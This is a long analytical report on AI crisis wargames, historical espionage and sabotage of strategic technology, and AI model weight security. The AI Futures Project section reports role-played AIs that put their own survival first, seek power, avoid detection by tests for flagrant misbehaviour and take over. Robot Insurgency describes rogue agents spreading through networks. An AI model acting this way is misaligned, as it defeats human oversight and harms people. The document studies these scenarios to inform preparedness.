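Theories of deterrence depend on guesses about how frightened officials would behave. In many tabletop exercises, people playing cabinet members, company executives or an AI must decide whether to race a rival, attack it, make a deal with it or switch something off.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has run hundreds of simulations in its "Day After AGI" series, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Rich Girven, who works on the series, earlier counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play.

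*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. They play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players hear a briefing, discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse. At the end, the facilitator asks players what they now think of their first decisions.

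Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". A few runs are enough to find out which questions people ask first, which options occur to them and where they disagree, but the runs are poor evidence of how often real leaders would choose each option. The players know that nobody will be hurt, and RAND invited many of them because they already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. The samples are also small. If real cabinets chose an option half the time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that four cabinets picked at random all chose it.

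### What being first is worth

Six groups played Two Moonshots, a scenario in which the United States may be winning the race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that its model has reached what it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

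Players had to judge two technical claims, China's timetable and the company's account of its own model, and they wanted the government to be able to check both. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) write in another *Infinite Potential* report that players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to speed up American work on AI. Players also looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. That access might help the companies, but it would also make them more valuable targets for spies.

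The groups disagreed most about what the first country to reach AGI would gain. Players who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. They more seriously considered measures that would help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Other players worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind, and some of their recommendations would have traded part of the American lead for an understanding with China.

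The scenario doesn't settle which group was right. Players' views of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI, so two people with the same briefing could disagree about whether there was an emergency. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. Strategists who have had much more time still disagree about whether it would, so a president in such a crisis would probably have to choose between advisers with different theories.

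In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, China already has a cyber AI that outclasses American defences. Players reportedly wanted to acquire or disrupt it. These aims can conflict, because a thief needs the system to keep running and its owners to notice nothing, while sabotage may alert them and lead them to cut off access. Stealing a copy would leave China with its weapon, but American defenders could use the copy to find the weaknesses the Chinese model was exploiting. Disabling the original would not help them find those weaknesses. Building an equal model would avoid both kinds of intrusion but leave the United States exposed until the model was ready.

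### An attack by an unknown culprit

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players can consider military action against states that may be involved, or shutting down digital systems in case AI agents are spreading through them.

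RAND ran the scenario four times over two months from spring 2025. All four groups first tried to work out who was behind the attack, because their best responses to different culprits were incompatible. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Players were also pushed towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones, because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

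Players proposed some steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous machines. A general shutdown was much harder because players did not know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could turn them off. They wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug first but did not have one, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors instead.

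Any shutdown would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players wanted physical off switches built into the machines, since a compromised robot might not respond to a remote command. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. Putting a switch on every machine would be dangerous if an attacker or an abusive government gained control of the switches.

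The second turn is set a week later, after investigators have established that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate. All four groups wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then.

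Players also wanted to capture versions of the model, but unlike the governments in *Mission: Impossible*, they hoped to study them. A captured copy might help them trace the model's owner, judge the threat and design countermeasures, even if the model was hostile and they could never make it work for them. They thought the government might need AI companies' help with this, since most of the experts work there.

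In every run, some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research during a cyberattack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

By the second turn, every group wanted international cooperation that included China, and players thought a private channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, would help. They also feared that China and other states would exploit the emergency. A government that had blamed China in the first week and moved forces towards Taiwan would have found it much harder to ask for China's help in the second week.

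Of the 50 participants Smith and colleagues list, only 17 were current or former members of the government, and 11 of those played in the fourth run. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. A finding that "all four groups" wanted something is therefore better evidence of how policy researchers think than of how a cabinet would.

### When the government has less to hold on to

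RAND used the same two-turn method with European officials, in a project with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in each of three sessions. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, that criminals are using for cyberattacks. In the first turn, the cabinet has some leverage over the model. In the second, it loses that leverage when a rival releases the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards.

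The change between turns separates two problems that crisis stories often merge. A government that can press a developer to restrict or withdraw a model has an option short of force. Once anyone can download an equivalent, shutting down the first model mostly harms its legitimate users, and the cabinet must focus on defending whatever criminals may attack.

*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes an exercise in which players receive ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. They later learn of signs of foreign interference and the possible discovery of AGI. The cause of the crisis is less clear than in Robot Insurgency, where players weighed a foreign state and a rogue AI as alternative culprits, because in the IST exercise both might be involved. Both are involved in the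 sequel to *AI 2027*, where a model helps foreign thieves to steal it.

### Falling behind in Intelligence Rising

In RAND's exercises, the American players are all on the same side, and nobody plays China. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of very powerful AI, usually has four competing teams, which represent governments such as those of the United States and China, and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four or five hours. Facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games over four years, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

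Military action is the result most relevant to preventive sabotage. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), states that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. The players' use of force is unscripted and roughly matches what MAIM predicts.

"Sometimes" is hard to turn into a rate, because the facilitators were drawing on their own experience of running the games, which differed in length and in who played. Concern about conflict may also have grown partly because players in 2024 had probably heard much more about an AI race than players in 2020.

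Players who start a war in a game also suffer none of the destruction a real war would bring. In the invented example of a rival facing tight security, the expected loss from attacking was 44, one point less than from stealing. If escalation did the rival no harm, that loss would fall to 20 and attacking would clearly be better. Players don't ignore escalation entirely, because they want to play their parts well, but games like this probably still overstate how readily a government would attack. However, real leaders face domestic pressures that a game leaves out, and some of those could push them towards war.

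Facilitators also found that cybersecurity mattered repeatedly and that players had trouble making their international agreements robust. The rules let players act in secret, so a team can look cooperative while doing something else. In one game, an experienced player running China began with secret moves backed by large resources while the other players were still learning how to use their turns. A skilled player can make a strategy look stronger than it is, so nobody could tell from that game alone whether China did well because of its position or its player.

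### Pausing, seizing and running on

The AI Futures Project's exercises also have somebody play the AI. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen people, held in June 2025 or shortly before. One played the American president, another the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everybody working on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

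Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values, and the result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. He notes that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than he did. A human playing a superhuman AI may therefore make it too easy to beat, though the facilitator can compensate by being generous about what the AI achieves.

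Two later games differed mainly in which government was determined to prevent a disaster. The first resembled Plan A, an American-led slowdown that Kokotajlo, according to Rodriguez and Cox, proposes but does not predict. The American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the group expects, and it led an agreement to pause development for as long as possible. China accepted because it would otherwise have lost the race. It had a counterproposal, but could not win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily.

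In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried player. It considered both an AI takeover and American domination unacceptable. The other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to behave, and the AIs won easily. China had less compute and little to offer the American government and the leading company, neither of which cared much about takeover. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time. Kokotajlo thought China could still have played more aggressively.

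American companies in the second game had no clear reason to stop running their models. The AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits, and the companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would not have committed. It also gained influence by advising people. Once AI advisers were capable enough, everyone important needed one, and the AIs used disagreements between humans to advance their own aims. Real AIs may be less persuasive than those in the game.

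The closest thing to seizing a model happened during a power struggle inside an American AI company. It mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The AI player treated copies with different instructions as separate agents, and they often came into conflict. Whoever took over the building could redirect many copies without retraining them or stealing anything. But the AI also had its own aims, and to the extent that it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, it put principles such as human rights ahead of the system prompt.

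The number of copies mattered less than the hardware available to run them, so a thief with a copy of the leading model but few chips would have had little influence. There were in principle thousands or millions of AI factions, but the five largest controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. One company's AIs began as about 20% of the AI population and at one point made up slightly more than half.

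At another point, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute, but the humans still lost. The strikes shifted the contest from existing machines to chip production, and made Taiwan more important because a month of its output was now larger relative to the compute that remained.

### How the rules shape the result

| Exercise | Who plays the rival | Who plays the AI | What the designers decide beforehand |
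|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Nobody | Nobody | China starts a crash programme, and an American company says it has AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody | Nobody | A rogue AI is responsible and has already spread |
| Intelligence Rising | Other teams | No team in the usual line-up | Which governments and companies take part |
| AI Futures Project | Other players | A player | How fast AI improves, and the range of values it may have |

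Some of these decisions nearly determine the outcome. In Robot Insurgency, the AI has spread around the world before the players learn what it is, so they cannot end the crisis by destroying a single copy. Smith and colleagues explain that the team deliberately emphasised loss of control. This makes the exercise useful for planning, because players must consider other responses, but their pessimism about stopping the AI is not evidence that a real one would spread so far.

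The choice of roles has a similar effect. RAND's players learn about China from briefings, so the exercises can show what Americans fear China will do, but not whether China would do it. A person playing China can surprise the others, but a Western player's idea of what Beijing wants may come from the same articles the other players have read.

The AI Futures Project's exercises and forecasts also influence each other. Earlier games helped shape *AI 2027*, which then set the pace of the game that Adler played, so later games that resemble the scenario are only weak evidence for it. Players with more time might have negotiated, improved their security or waited. If the dice had given the AI different values, Adler might have helped the president.

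Designers can learn more by changing one rule and running the exercise again. The two later games nearly allow such a comparison, but each took place only once, and the players' skill may have affected the results. RAND could make a better comparison with Robot Insurgency, although it made small changes to the scenario and options between the first four runs. Smith and colleagues propose future runs in which players can quickly identify the attacker, or in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If players who could quickly identify the attacker still recommended mobilising against China, faster attribution would be less useful than the first four groups supposed.

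## Historical cases of stealing and destroying strategic technology

Governments have tried to steal and sabotage strategic technology, and those attempts provide evidence about results that players in an exercise can only guess at. Writers on AI cite a few cases, including the Stuxnet worm and the leaks from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* refers to "many historical examples" of states sabotaging rival military projects. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the bomb, and considers how well the comparison fits.

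Historians can usually find out what a thief took or an attacker destroyed, and often what the other side knew about it. The time gained or lost is much harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

### Soviet spies and the bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. The Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British delegation, gave Moscow much of that design, and other spies supplied more. Stalin reportedly knew of the Manhattan Project long before Harry Truman did.

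Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, wrote that espionage had let it "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. The historian David Holloway believes the stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years, according to a profile by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years.

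Comparing the Soviet test with American forecasts could produce a much larger figure, but it would not measure what the spies contributed, because the forecasters may have underrated Soviet science and industry as well as Soviet spies. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 assessment that the Soviets would need five years to build a bomb. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, expected them to need at least four more years and said he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970.

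Even with the stolen documents, Soviet engineers still had to do the most laborious work themselves. They had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and spies could not supply the factories they needed.

The theft shortened the American lead in atomic weapons, and the Americans learned of it too late to prevent the copy. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, escaped public notice for 70 years. The discovery of the theft also gave the United States another reason to hurry towards the hydrogen bomb. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, Truman ordered work on the weapon to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the case affected that order but says it definitely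 influenced Truman's second directive on the weapon.

Some of the spies may have wanted to shorten the West's lead. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a few hoped a quick balance of terror would stop the West from starting a preventive war.

### A bomber copied part by part

Soviet engineers copied the B-29, the American bomber that dropped the atomic bombs, from complete aircraft. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In 1945 Stalin told the designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce the aircraft as exactly as possible.

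Tupolev's team took one bomber apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Copying the aircraft exactly still required a lot of new engineering. American manufacturers used aluminium sheet in inch-based thicknesses that Soviet mills did not make, so the engineers had to recalculate thicknesses and strengths across the airframe. They also fitted Soviet engines. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after Stalin's order, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

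The United States knew where its bombers had gone, but foreign observers got clear evidence of the copying only when Tu-4s, the Soviet copies of the B-29, flew over an air show near Moscow in August 1947. The Tu-4 gave the Soviet Union a long-range bomber that could carry an atomic bomb, when it had nothing else comparable. But the design was already ageing, and a few years later Soviet-built MiG-15 jets shot down B-29s over Korea.

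### Why stolen designs often disappoint

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying on that scale has since become harder. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. With more parts, there are many more ways for them to interfere with one another, and the tolerances are tighter. Three screw heads protruding an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment from radar.

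Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation, one of which is Germany's effort to match the British battleship *Dreadnought*. Britain commissioned the ship in 1906, and it made every other battleship obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though its navy, which had known of the concept since 1903, kept developing outdated designs until late 1905. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two navies' gunnery was similarly accurate, with 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hitting their targets.

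In the late 1990s, China began work on a stealth fighter to match the American F-22. It had far more money and better access to foreign technology than Germany had had, and it also had hackers. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes Gilli and Gilli on Chinese intrusions in 2007, 2009 and 2011. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the same two scholars recount that Russia and China also examined the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft without closing the gap. They judged that the Chinese fighter was still inferior after twenty years of work.

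The first of their two reasons is that an imitator needs an industry capable of using what it steals. The Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. It could make full use of the stolen information only after it bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba in the 1980s, in breach of Western export controls.

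The other reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is never written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly, and perhaps nobody could, so it is hard to pass on in documents. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a single defector could supply only a fraction of what the team knew. Owners can lose such knowledge too. From the 1990s the United States repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

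MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, took this argument furthest. They suggested that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them back would have to do something close to inventing them again. In a newspaper version, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they pointed out that Fuchs's information had not solved all the Soviet designers' problems. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took more than five years to build its own bomb after deciding to do so in 1947, while the Americans had needed about three. But Britain also spent far less, so missing know-how alone does not explain the extra years.

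An American experiment in the 1960s counts partly against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a credible bomb using only unclassified material, and they succeeded. But they did not have to make plutonium or machine any parts, and Gilli and Gilli expect imitators to struggle with production.

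Simpler weapons also spread more easily than stealth fighters. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about cruise and ballistic missiles, which many industrialised countries can build. Their comparison covers two cases, and their evidence on China ends in 2018. This evidence supports the narrower conclusion that theft helps least where the product is hardest to make.

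### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. The attack lasted less than two minutes. Saddam Hussein had wanted the reactor as a step towards a bomb. Advocates of preventive strikes have praised the raid ever since. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb by as many as 15 years.

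Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubted that the strike on Osiraq had delayed Iraq's nuclear program much at all. The CIA estimated that the reactor could make about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken Iraq under eight months to produce by the Israeli estimate and five years by the CIA's.

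These figures are based on the assumption that Iraq could have made the plutonium without interference, which Reiter doubts. French technicians worked at the site every day, and producing enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Once France noticed this, it could have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison and set him to work on a secret weapon. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while Jafar's staff pursued enriched uranium elsewhere. In 1990 Jafar expected that by 1993 or 1994 he would have the centrifuges needed to enrich uranium.

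Defenders of the raid reply that it forced Iraq into a harder method and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq would have had no bomb by then even without the raid, because its scientists had yet to solve several other problems, including the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on later Iraqi sources, partly supports both sides. The attack set off a new covert weapons programme that took a slower technical route, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon.

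Nobody can check whether Saddam would have expanded the programme without the raid, and some of the testimony comes from Iraqi scientists who accuse one another of exaggeration. It is clearer that the raid made outsiders lose sight of the programme. In 1991 American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites partly because the United States did not know they existed, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a successful strike can create this kind of false security.

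### How often states have attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) presents data on the occasions between 1941 and 2000 when a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

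In a later chapter, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, most of them during ongoing wars. The main attacks had uneven results.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in occupied Norway | The first raid failed; bombing in 1943 cost a few months' production; saboteurs then sank a ferry carrying heavy water |
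| 1980 | Iran | Osirak | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak | Reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Unfinished power reactor at Bushehr, Iran | Varying damage over several raids |
| 1991 | United States | Many Iraqi sites | Heavy damage to some; others escaped |
| 1993 | United States | Enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, Iraq | One enrichment method significantly curtailed |
| 2007 | Israel | Reactor at al Kibar, Syria | Heavily damaged; Syria bulldozed the remains |

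Attacks that states considered but abandoned are at least as relevant to AI as those they carried out. President Kennedy's government discussed using nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese facilities in 1969, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the expected military consequences, and Indian restraint partly to fear of condemnation. Such fears may therefore have more influence on whether a government attacks than on whether it considers attacking.

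Almost none of the states attacked had nuclear weapons. In the main exception, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991 and missed. The record therefore suggests that the United States or China might plan a strike on the other, but it includes no successful strike on a nuclear power.

The number of targets also matters. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility. Fuhrmann noted that Iran had several, which made a successful attack less likely, and he did not know whether anyone would attempt one. Israel and the United States both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In a leaked early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards said the delay was up to two years.

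### Stuxnet and the range of its estimates

Estimates for Stuxnet vary even more. The worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, altered the speed of centrifuge motors at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

The security company Kaspersky thought the Stuxnet worm might have set Iran's nuclear programme back five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Ralph Langner, one of the first experts to analyse the code, suggested a delay of two years in The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, found that the worm had slowed the Natanz plant's expansion but had not stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched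 uranium, the newspaper Dawn reported. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage circumstantial and thought the worm might even have helped Iran overall.

Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her argument that the attack revealed weaknesses Iran could then correct, and that Iran had more centrifuges running afterwards. The increase makes a five-year delay hard to believe, but it does not prove that the attack helped Iran, which might have expanded faster without it.

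The Iranians probably did not know at first why their centrifuges were breaking. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in the Iran Times, said that Iran shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, which probably limited further damage but also reduced production. The institute's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reasons that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but might have succeeded for a while if they wanted limited damage that was hard to detect. Iran would have detected a more destructive worm sooner.

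After an explosion damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iranian officials estimated a delay of several months, while outside experts estimated one or two years (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020). Governments on both sides have reasons to misstate such figures. Counting the broken machines would not show which estimate is right, because the length of the delay depends on repairs and spare capacity.

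### Using a secret without losing it

British codebreakers in the Second World War were similarly limited in how far they could use their advantage. Germany encrypted its military radio messages with the Enigma machine. The British seized codebooks and settings from German ships and submarines, which helped them read naval messages that their mathematicians could not otherwise have broken in time. The Germans could have made this material worthless by changing their procedures, so it was valuable only as long as they did not know the British had it.

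In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decoded messages to hunt down the supply ships that had supported the battleship *Bismarck*. The Admiralty decided to spare two of them so that the Germans would not suspect their codes had been broken, but British warships came across both by chance and attacked. The Germans investigated and blamed causes other than broken codes. In the Mediterranean, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to be seen near a convoy before they attacked it, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found the convoy.

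In February 1942 the German submarine service added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines, and for about ten months the British could not read most of its Atlantic messages. Codebooks from a sinking submarine, *U-559*, helped them read the messages again. Two British sailors drowned while retrieving the codebooks.

Secrecy also limited how the Americans and British could use the Soviet messages they decoded after the war in a project called Venona. Pruitt explains for the History Channel that prosecutors could not use Venona evidence in court because the project was classified until 1995, so many suspected spies were never tried. The decoded messages pointed to Fuchs, but according to The Scientist's *The Fuchs Case*, the authorities needed a confession to convict him without revealing how they had identified him.

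### How far the comparison with AI holds

Stolen weights do not lose their value in this way when the victim discovers the theft, because a developer cannot change the stolen copy as Germany could change its codes. The Enigma problem does apply to any continuing access a thief has to the developer's network, and to any knowledge of a flaw in a model the victim still uses. If a government exploited such a flaw openly, it would prompt the developer to fix it.

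Weights also avoid much of the difficulty that Gilli and Gilli describe, because they are a finished product rather than a blueprint. A model would still run if everyone who had trained it left the company, whereas the United States could not make Fogbank without the people who knew how. Tacit knowledge still matters if the thief wants to train a successor, although a stolen model that is good at AI research might supply some of it.

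A thief who steals an AI model's weights immediately needs hardware to run them. In *Wasting Assets*, published in the London Review of Books, MacKenzie observed that a washing machine is no use when the electricity fails, and that poor countries are littered with technologies cut off from the networks that supported them. Weights would be similarly limited without enough advanced chips. The Soviet propeller is the closest precedent, because the Soviets had the secret but lacked a machine that export controls kept out of reach. The Tu-4 is a better precedent for how quickly stolen technology becomes outdated. It took two years to copy and was still useful, but a copied AI model might be out of date within months.

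The destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a poor precedent for destroying an AI model. Iraq could not keep a spare reactor, and France declined to rebuild the one it lost, whereas a developer can keep backups of a finished model. Chip factories are more like the reactor because they are few, expensive and slow to replace.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models attacks on compute and finds that they would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years but not prevent it. The attacks cannot undo improvements in algorithms, and the victim can give its surviving chips to its leading company. In some of the model's scenarios, that response cancels most of the delay, much as Saddam's reaction to Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor may have cancelled Israel's gain.

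A short delay could still matter more in AI than it did in the nuclear cases. Iraq's programme ran for well over a decade, so a few months made little difference. In *AI 2027*, an attack that stopped the American leader for half a year could put its Chinese rival ahead, provided the rival kept its own computers running. But a Chinese attack on the factories in Taiwan would also cut off chips that China buys or smuggles.

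## How well AI models are protected, and what has been copied

A thief inside an AI company's network might copy a finished model in an afternoon, and would need no factory to make it work. By comparison, Soviet engineers needed two years to copy a bomber they already had. Whether a thief can do this depends on the company's defences, which specialists usually grade on a five-step scale that RAND published in May 2024.

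### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine categories that range from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It includes most of them because someone had already used them against a real computer system. It also includes some newer attacks on AI software because most of the experts who commented on them thought them likely.

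RAND researchers also sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money and time, and estimated with experts' help how likely each class was to succeed with each method of attack. They estimated that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-funded state hackers have more than an 80% chance. These estimates are rough averages of the experts' opinions, which sometimes differed sharply.

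Each security level (SL) is a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
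| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An ordinary state operation in this table costs at most about an eighth of what RAND says OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. For a government that wants a frontier model, stealing one from a company at SL3 would therefore be much cheaper than training one. Even SL4 might not deter a government willing to spend a hundred times as much on the theft.

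A thief needs only one working route. If ten routes each had a 20% chance of success and were independent, a thief who tried them all would have an 89% chance of getting in. Real routes are not independent, because one good defence can block several and a failed attempt may alert the company. But a company still can't rely on a single strong barrier, which is why RAND recommends several layers of defence.

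RAND's most urgent recommendations in 2024 were fairly ordinary. It advised companies to give fewer people access to the weights, hire outsiders to attack their systems, and harden the interfaces through which staff use a model. Few employees need to read the weights themselves, so most can work through an interface that returns only the model's answers. RAND found that few companies had taken these steps, although all could within a year. Some of the measures for SL5 did not yet exist in a usable form.

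RAND's security levels apply only to weights, so a company could reach SL5 and still fail to keep its methods secret. RAND excluded the secrecy of source code, training data and model architecture from the study, and noted that an engineer can memorize an architecture and take it elsewhere.

### The ratings in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below it. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to the Greek news site Protothema. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

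Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state hackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In Protothema's account, neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic had already conceded much of it in an August risk report, which said that its measures could not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level.

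In his forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean predicted that the leading company's weights would be protected at SL3 in December 2026, which was about right. He expected SL5 a year later, but a company that has not fully reached SL3 would have to improve very quickly to meet that date.

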